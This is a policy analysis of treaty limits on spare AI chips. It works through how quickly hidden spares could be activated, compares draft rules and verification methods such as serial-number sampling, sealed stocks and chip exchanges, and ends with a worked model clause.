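These estimates assume that a technician needs two hours to fit a loose GPU and four hours to mount, cable and start a complete eight-GPU server. A team of 500 technicians on ten-hour shifts could then fit 2,500 loose GPUs a day, or install 1,250 servers containing 10,000 GPUs.

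| What the country has in storage | What is still missing | Time for 5,000 chips | Time for 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete servers, with a prepared hall | Mounting and cabling | Half a day | 5 days |
| Loose chips, with servers that have empty sockets | Fitting the chips | 2 days | 20 days |
| Complete servers, no prepared hall | Power, cooling and network | Weeks | Months |
| Loose chips, no servers | Servers as well as a hall | Months | Many months |

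Testing would add a few days, although a country in a hurry might skip it. The last two rows are rougher guesses. Meta took months to build its cluster of 129,000 H100s, even though it was working in the open and could empty existing data centres.

Power is a serious obstacle only for the larger pools. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI cluster in March 2025, had hardware worth an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, $7 billion would buy around 220,000 chips, which works out to roughly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A pool of 50,000 chips would need nearly 70 megawatts, and a pool of 5,000 about 7. The million chips already in service would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, so a country could probably free up 7 megawatts by switching off other computers, and inspectors might not see any change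 in the power bill.

#### How quickly inspectors would notice

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, proposes a timetable that can be compared with these estimates. Each country would give an international agency an updated register of its chip clusters at least every 90 days and announce any planned transfer of chips 14 days in advance. If the agency suspected a violation, it could call a challenge inspection, and the country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

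Suppose a country files an accurate register and starts fitting its loose spares into hidden servers the next day, and that each chip begins work as soon as it is installed. By the time the next register is due, the 0.5% pool would have done 1.5e25 operations, the 2% pool 5.9e25, the 5% pool 1.4e26 and the 14% pool 3e26. Even the smallest total is 15 times the draft's limit of 1e24. To stop the 0.5% pool at that limit, inspectors would have to notice the missing chips within about a week.

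Besides the register, inspectors would have continuous monitoring at declared sites, which under the draft may include tamper-proof cameras. A camera on a storeroom door could reveal missing chips within hours. Inspectors would then have to find where the chips had gone. According to the commentary on the draft, data centres with 10,000 chips are relatively easy to locate, it is unclear whether those with 1,000 are, and those with fewer than 100 are likely to be difficult to find. A 5% pool in a single building would probably be found.

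A hidden reserve could be split between several buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several sites with, say, 5,000 chips each could carry out one large training run together. A country could spread 50,000 spares over ten such sites, each in the size range where the commentary is uncertain. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres. The draft treaty also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, so inspectors could not visit every suspicious warehouse.

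### What published proposals would mean for spares

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. Their agreement puts the United States and China in charge, whereas the version on the book's website creates a new international agency. Both require any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility.

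The definition seems to cover any chips in the same place, connected or not. If so, a storeroom with 17 loose H100s would count. The 13 spares of a 1,000-chip operator would fall below the threshold, but the 560 spares of the 100,000-chip example fleet would be 35 times the threshold. A country could not avoid the rule by storing them in 35 separate places, because the draft forbids splitting up clusters to escape monitoring.

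MIRI chose a threshold of 16 chips because, on the commentary's assumptions, that many would need two years to reach 1e24 operations. On the assumptions used here, they would need about five years. The threshold therefore fits the treaty's training limit closely, but it does not limit the number of spares. The drafts have no ceiling on total chips and treat spares as another group of chips to monitor, so a country could hold 50,000 spares in a declared storeroom.

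The draft could still slow repairs. If sending a failed chip to the manufacturer counts as a transfer, the chip cannot leave for 14 days. At the middle replacement rate, that would add about 230 chips to the 493 already in repair in the example fleet, an increase of nearly half. The draft also bans reusing parts from broken chips without special permission, which would restrict the repair firms described earlier. Neither effect looks deliberate, and a standing permission for repair shipments would remove most of the burden.

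New chips would be monitored from the factory until they were installed in a declared cluster. *If Anyone Builds It* presents the alternative of banning AI chip production altogether, which would remove the risk of diversion at the factory but give up the chips' peaceful uses. Spares would matter more under such a ban, because they would be the only source of additional computing power.

#### Verification reports

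The UN scientific advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists two ways to use hardware for verification. Governments could control the movement of chips or change the chips' design. For spares, movement controls are available now, while design changes would take years.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what AI chips are doing: security features inside the chip, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, which would include the spares of a country with a million chips but not the example fleet's 560 spares.

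Network taps and power sensors would record nothing from a chip in storage, and they could show that the declared clusters were complying while the spares were running somewhere else. Features built into the chip would move with it, but Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around both these features and the external devices until research has progressed. That leaves human sources, which may work better against a large reserve than a small one. Activating 50,000 chips in a few weeks would involve hundreds of technicians, any of whom might talk, whereas a few dozen trusted people could install 5,000 in a month.

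#### Destroying a share of the chips

Some AI safety researchers have suggested a simpler bargain in which each country destroys an agreed share of its chips once AI reaches a certain level. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed much more easily than they can tell what a working chip is computing.

Chips outside the count can leave a country with many more than an agreement intends. Suppose a country with a million chips agrees to destroy 90% of them but hides 50,000. It destroys 90% of the 950,000 it declares and is left with 145,000, 45% more than the 100,000 intended. If the agreement exempted spares and set the allowance at 5% of the original fleet, the country could legally keep 50,000 spares, half as many as the 100,000 chips it was meant to have in service. The allowance would have to be a share of the surviving fleet, which at the middle rate needs only about 560 spares.

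#### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that is also a policy proposal. In it the United States and China take joint control of chip production, locate existing chips and move them to data centres that each side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor, says the group expects to find 98.5% of the chips and assumes a cheating country would hide the other 1.5%. It calculates that a secret project with that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

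If China has two million H100-equivalents, a 1.5% allowance is 30,000. Those chips could do 2e25 operations in about 20 days, and at that rate a secret project could pass MIRI's limit on its first day. The AI Futures Project is less alarmed because the monitored data centres would have far more computing power and their AI would keep advancing. Scher and colleagues reject that comparison because they think the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share.

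This disagreement determines what kind of spares limit makes sense. If any large training run is dangerous, the limit should be a number of chips. A percentage will do if the danger is one country overtaking the others, but it still has to be small. An unmonitored 5% allowance on top of 1.5% hidden would more than quadruple the computing power available to a secret project. The decade is also a rough estimate, since *Additional Research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

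One commenter on the scenario proposed a variant that would restrict the supply of computing power but let research on algorithms continue, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years. Under this variant, fleets would grow slowly while better algorithms made each stored chip more useful, so a spares allowance that looked safe at the start would have to shrink.

### The case for a generous limit and the case for a tight one

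A country that openly broke a treaty would not need its spares. Its million installed chips could do 5e26 operations in 14.6 days, and adding 50,000 spares would shorten that to 13.9. On this view, negotiators who spend months reducing the allowance from 5% to 0.5% gain less than a day's warning and risk leaving operators short of chips after a bad batch or a trade dispute.

Supporters of a generous limit can also argue that nobody knows the total number of chips precisely. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its estimate of the world's stock by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is ten times a spares limit of 0.5%. Its estimate of smuggling to China ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A government that cannot count the other side's chips to within 5% might do better to spend its inspectors' time on the main count rather than on spares.

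The case for a tight limit on spares is strongest for secret violations. Installed chips would be under observation, so a country could not easily use them for a forbidden run. Spares would be the largest legal stock of chips that were supposed to be idle, and they would add to whatever the country had hidden. A country with 15,000 hidden chips and 50,000 working spares could do 2e25 operations in nine days. With only 5,000 spares, it would need 29 days, which gives inspectors about three times as long to detect the run.

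Setting the limit too low would also have very different consequences from setting it too high. If a treaty allowed 5,140 spares and the worst case for repairs proved true, about 12,900 sockets would be empty, and the country would lose 1.3% of its computing power until the parties raised the limit. If the treaty allowed 50,000 spares and the middle estimate was right, the country would have about 45,000 working chips in storage and no reason to give them up.

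On balance, the tight limit is better for spares that a country keeps in its own storerooms. The argument about open violations is correct, but it applies to any limit on spares, including none at all, and a treaty that permits a million installed chips already depends on monitoring them. A large stock would be reasonable if inspectors held the chips under seal and exchanged them one for one for failed chips. A country could still seize the stock, but the inspectors would see it, and installing 50,000 loose chips would then take about 20 days even if empty servers were waiting.

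## How to write the limit and check that it is kept

A spares sub-limit has to suit honest operators whose replacement rate could be anywhere from 3% to 11% a year, without leaving room for a reserve. Negotiators could write it in at least four ways:

- A flat percentage lets a country keep spares equal to, say, 2% of its installed chips.
- A formula calculates the allowance from the replacement rate and repair turnaround that the country declares, plus a margin of three standard deviations.
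- A capped percentage is also 2%, but never more than 10,000 chips per country.
- A one-for-one exchange lets the country keep a float, a small working stock, of 0.5%. It gets a new chip only when it hands over a failed one.

The table compares them, assuming that repairs take 30 days and exchanges take 14. The surplus is the allowance minus the pool (including the margin) that repairs would need at the low replacement rate of 3%.

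| Rule | Allowance, 100,000 chips | Allowance, a million chips | Surplus, a million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 2% | 2,000 | 20,000 | 17,400 |
| Formula, honest declaration | 290 | 2,600 | None |
| Formula, country claims 11% and 60 days | 1,940 | 18,500 | 15,900 |
| 2%, at most 10,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 7,400 |
| Exchange with a 0.5% float | 500 | 5,000 | 3,700 |

At the high rate (11%), none of these rules would leave sockets empty on a typical day, as long as the formula uses the true rate and exchanges take 14 days. If exchanges took 30 days, a million-chip fleet would have about 4,000 empty sockets, or 0.4%.

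The formula suits an honest operator best, but its allowance depends on numbers the country supplies. It also lags behind changes in the failure rate. If the allowance for the example fleet were based on last year's 3% failure rate and the rate rose to 6%, the operator would have 294 spares for 493 chips in repair, and about 200 sockets would be empty. The cap is simpler, but it makes no difference to a country with fewer than 500,000 chips.

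The first three rules also have a weakness that the table does not show. They limit how many spares a country holds at one time, but not how many chips it may write off and replace. Suppose 3% of a million chips fail in a year and the country reports that 11% did. It could write off 80,000 working chips and buy 80,000 new ones without exceeding its allowance. It could do this every year, and 80,000 chips is more than four times the largest surplus in the table. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues prevents this by counting a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. A one-for-one exchange has the same effect, because a country that keeps the old chip gets no new one.

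An exchange burdens honest operators more than the other rules do. They have to package and hand over about 6,000 chips a year from the example fleet, and they depend on someone else to send replacements. They also lose chips that a workshop could have repaired. If half of the 6,000 were repairable, replacing those 3,000 at about $31,000 each would cost about $94 million a year. Repairing them would cost $4 million to $8 million, judging by the Chinese repair firms' prices. The inspectors could avoid most of that waste by having the chips repaired and using them as replacements. With that change, the exchange looks like the best of the four rules.

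### What statistics can catch

At a 6% annual failure rate, the example fleet would have about 6,000 failures a year. If chips fail independently, chance would rarely move that total by more than about 230 in either direction (three standard deviations, or 3 × √6,000). If a country declared a 6% rate and then reported 7,000 failures, chance could not explain the extra 1,000, which is 13 standard deviations.

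The country could instead claim that its true rate is 7%. Inspectors would struggle to refute this, since any rate from 3% to 11% is plausible. The gap between those two rates, 8,000 failures a year, is about 35 times the range that chance explains. Comparing the country with others wouldn't settle it either, since Meta's two research clusters had very different replacement rates despite using identical chips.

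Comparing a country's failures with its own past failures works better. If audited failures rose from 3,000 to 4,000 in a year, inspectors could be sure that something had changed and could ask what. The country might have a legitimate explanation, such as heavier workloads or older chips. This comparison would miss a country that had exaggerated its failures from the first year, because its count would not jump.

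Random variation in failures would also hide small diversions. A million-chip fleet would have 60,000 failures a year at the middle rate, give or take about 735. If a country secretly kept 700 extra chips, its failure total would look normal, yet those chips could reach the draft agreement's training limit of 1e24 operations in about six weeks. If technicians always replaced whole eight-GPU boards, the range would be 2.8 times as wide, because chips would come out in groups.

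### Checking the failed chips

Inspectors who want to know whether a reported failure is real therefore need the chip. Even then, they may not be able to tell, because some faulty chips pass tests and honest operators sometimes remove chips that work. If one in six removed chips normally worked, a test of 200 would find about 33 working chips, and could find as many as 49 by chance. A country could add roughly 500 working chips to a year's 6,000 removals before the result looked suspicious.

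If the country has to hand the chips over, this matters much less. A country that gives up a working H100 and receives another gains at most a less worn chip. The inspectors then need to check only that the chip handed over is a real H100 and is the one on the register.

#### Serial numbers

Several proposals start with a register of individual chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests tracking each advanced chip from fabrication to destruction, with producers and resellers reporting every transfer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would store serial numbers and ownership histories in a tamper-resistant database. Scher and colleagues' draft requires serial numbers "where available".

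Inspectors can check a register by choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips, a procedure that *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes in detail. Checking about 600 chips would give them a 95% chance of noticing that 0.5% of the fleet was missing, whether it had 100,000 chips or a million. An operator could claim that it had just shipped a missing chip elsewhere, so the same paper suggests requiring sites to hold each chip for a minimum period before sending it on.

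The chip also has to match its label. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. According to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the indictment alleges that one of them, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, helped stage dummy servers in December 2025. He also allegedly made false statements to a Commerce Department officer who was inspecting servers in storage. The real servers had already gone to China. Fox News reports that prosecutors described thousands of nonworking replicas, which the defendants allegedly used to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team.

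*Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes camera footage of workers using hair dryers to move serial-number stickers from real servers to dummies. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Another defendant, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The company is not a defendant.

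In August 2026, Taiwan indicted nine people who allegedly helped forge documents to cover up illegal exports of AI servers to China. They include a senior manager at Nvidia, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica. If the allegations are true, a treaty could not rely on the manufacturer's staff to vouch for the records.

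The American case resembles what a spares limit would have to prevent, because the alleged deception concerned hardware in storage. Nobody expects a stored server to be running, so an empty shell can pass for a real one. The defendants were private individuals, and a government would have more people and money for the same trick.

Inspectors can check the sticker on a working chip by connecting the chip to their own test machine and reading its serial number electronically. This does not work for a chip that will not start, and a dummy would look much the same. An identifier built into the chip would help, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats it as an open question how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip.

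#### Sample tests

To check dead chips, inspectors would have to look inside them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes something similar for new chips with built-in monitoring hardware. Testers would take a random sample, perhaps one in 1,000, and image some of the chips in great detail to check that they match the approved design. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). A footnote in the paper mislabels this as the chance that the sample includes none.

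The same sampling rate would be too low for failed chips. If a country put 100 dummies among the 6,000 chips it handed over in a year, a one-in-1,000 sample would be six chips, with a 10% chance of including a dummy. Inspectors would need to examine about 180 chips for a 95% chance.

#### Storage and destruction

Chips outside servers are easier to monitor than chips in use. Scher and Thiergart point out that a country can show that chips are idle by leaving them stacked on a table. Cameras also raise fewer secrecy problems in a storeroom, where no chips are running, than in a data centre. However, as with Iran's stored centrifuges, seals and cameras reveal a removal but do not prevent it.

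Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. A country might falsely report that it has melted a chip, so *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends that inspectors watch the destruction and that surveillance equipment run when they are absent. Inspectors should examine chips before they are destroyed, since watching the destruction of a dummy would make a false record look reliable. The paper's alternative is to hold chips until they are obsolete, but that would take much longer if a treaty stopped the production of better ones.

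None of these checks can find chips that were never on the register. In Iraq, international inspectors missed a secret nuclear weapons programme that operated in buildings next to the declared facilities they were visiting. Inspectors at a spares depot should therefore be able to enter neighbouring rooms and buildings. They could also interview repair technicians privately, since the technicians know how many chips they removed.

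### Hard cases

New models may fail much more often than the H100. Microsoft's cluster of new accelerators had about seven times as many disruptions per server in its early months as Meta's Llama 3 run, although many of those disruptions probably did not require a new chip. If 20% of a new model's chips needed replacing in the first year, a fleet of 100,000 would need about 850 spares with 14-day exchanges. A float of 1% for the first year would cover that. The 1% float should apply only to chips of the new model. Otherwise, a country could buy a few of them to raise the allowance for its whole fleet.

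Small operators face two problems. Scher and colleagues' draft sets a monitoring threshold of 16 chips, so a company with two H100 servers is exactly at the threshold, and one spare on its shelf would make the site subject to monitoring. Small fleets also need more spares per chip. At the middle rate, a thousand operators with 1,000 chips each would need about eight spares apiece, or 8,000 in total, while a shared national depot could serve them all with about 2,400. Small operators could therefore keep no spares and have the depot send them replacements by courier.

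Statistics help most with bad batches. A batch of 5,000 normal chips would have about 74 failures in 90 days at the middle rate, and chance would rarely raise that above 100. If an operator reported 500, either the batch was bad or the operator had chosen to remove those chips. Inspectors could find out which by examining a few dozen of them at random.

Operators also keep retired chips for parts. If the owner of the example fleet retired 1,000 old servers and stripped them, it would have 8,000 loose chips, 16 times its float. The owner should instead leave the chips in their servers, where they count towards the main limit, until it hands them over. The ban on reusing parts in Scher and colleagues' draft needs to cover only the processor and its memory, because fans, power supplies and cables cannot train a model.

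Commercial secrecy is harder to resolve. A table of failures by model and operator would embarrass manufacturers and might reveal how hard a company works its chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes a general trade-off between the transparency that shows compliance and the secrecy that protects a state. A formula based on declared failure rates makes the trade-off worse, because every operator has to justify its rate. Under an exchange, inspectors still learn how many chips each operator hands over, but they can keep those figures confidential and publish one national total a year.

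Earlier treaties let inspectors count weapons without seeing secrets. Under New START, for example, countries put soft covers over the warheads on an opened missile to hide their design. A failed chip probably reveals less than a warhead, since its main memory loses its contents without power and Nvidia already sells chips of the same design. The locations of chips at military sites would be more sensitive, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were.

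### A worked clause

The following clause combines the exchange with a percentage and a cap. "Inspectorate" means whatever body the parties set up to monitor the treaty.

1. A party shall keep no more than 0.5% of its installed chips, and no more than 5,000 chips, outside servers. This float includes chips on the shelf, in transit and awaiting handover, whether or not they work. Chips in standby servers count towards the main limit.
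2. An operator that removes a failed chip shall report its serial number within two days and hand it to the inspectorate within seven. The inspectorate shall deliver a replacement within a further seven days. The replacement shall be the same model or, if none is available, a model with no more computing capacity.
3. The inspectorate shall keep replacement chips under joint seal in the party's territory, up to 1.5% of the party's installed chips. These do not count towards the float.
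4. Each quarter, the inspectorate shall examine at least 200 of the chips it has received, chosen at random. It may have chips repaired and add them to the sealed stock. It shall destroy the others while representatives of the parties watch.
5. A party with a defective batch may borrow chips from the sealed stock, up to a further 0.5% of its installed chips. Its request shall list the serial numbers of the batch. The loan lasts 30 days. The other parties may extend it to 120 days in total once the inspectorate has examined a random sample of the batch. When the loan ends, the party shall hand over as many chips as it borrowed and receive no replacements for them.
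6. For 12 months after a party first receives a new model, its float for chips of that model is 1%, up to 10,000 chips.
7. The parties shall review the percentages 12 months after the treaty enters into force and every two years after that. The inspectorate shall recalculate them from the number of chips that failed and the average exchange time. Until the parties agree on new figures, the lower of the old and recalculated percentages applies.

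#### An ordinary year

In the example fleet, the float would be 500 chips. At the middle rate, the operator would hand over about 16 chips a day. On average, 230 chips would be waiting for exchange and 270 would be on the shelf. At the high rate, about 420 would be waiting and 80 on the shelf. If deliveries to the sealed stock stopped, its 1,500 chips would last about 90 days at the middle rate and 50 at the high rate.

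The quarterly sample would be 200 of about 1,500 chips handed over. If 25 of the 1,500 were dummies, the sample would have a 97% chance of including at least one. A country with a million chips would hand over 15,000 a quarter, and a sample of 200 would have only an even chance of including at least one of 50 dummies. Countries with more chips therefore need larger samples, but even 1,000 examinations a quarter would be only about 11 a day.

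#### A bad batch

Suppose 5,000 chips in the example fleet turn out to be defective and the operator removes them over 90 days. About 1,010 chips would be waiting for exchange at any time, twice the float, so about 510 sockets would be empty without a loan. The loan raises the float to 1,000 chips, which would keep the sockets full if the operator spread the removals over about 103 days. The operator would still have time to finish the exchanges before the 120-day limit.

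The 30-day period comes from Scher and colleagues' draft, which lets the head of the technical body change some thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governments approve it. Here the same arrangement gives an operator quick relief and keeps a temporary allowance from becoming permanent. A country that falsely reported a defective batch would gain at most 500 extra chips for 120 days, or 5,000 if its fleet had a million chips.

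#### The sealed stock and the review

The sealed stock is the riskiest part of the clause. A country with a million chips would have 15,000 under seal and 5,000 in its float. If it seized the sealed chips, it would have a reserve of 20,000, or 2%, enough to perform 2e25 operations in about 29 days, and the inspectors might not be able to stop it. The parties could cut the sealed stock to 0.5%, which would cover a month of failures at the middle rate, or keep part of it in a third country. Either choice would leave operators more exposed to a political dispute over deliveries.

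The first review could change the float considerably. If 3% of the chips in the example fleet failed in the first year and exchanges took 14 days, the recalculated float would be about 150 chips, or 0.15% of the fleet. If 11% failed, it would be about 480 chips, so the 0.5% float would hardly change.

A country that wanted to keep the larger float could make its replacement rate look higher by handing over working chips. It would lose little, because it would receive a new chip for each one. The review should therefore count only the proportion of handed-over chips that the sample tests confirm as faulty. Testing 800 chips a year would estimate that proportion to within about five percentage points. The tests would miss some chips with real but intermittent faults, so the recalculated float might be slightly too small for an honest operator.
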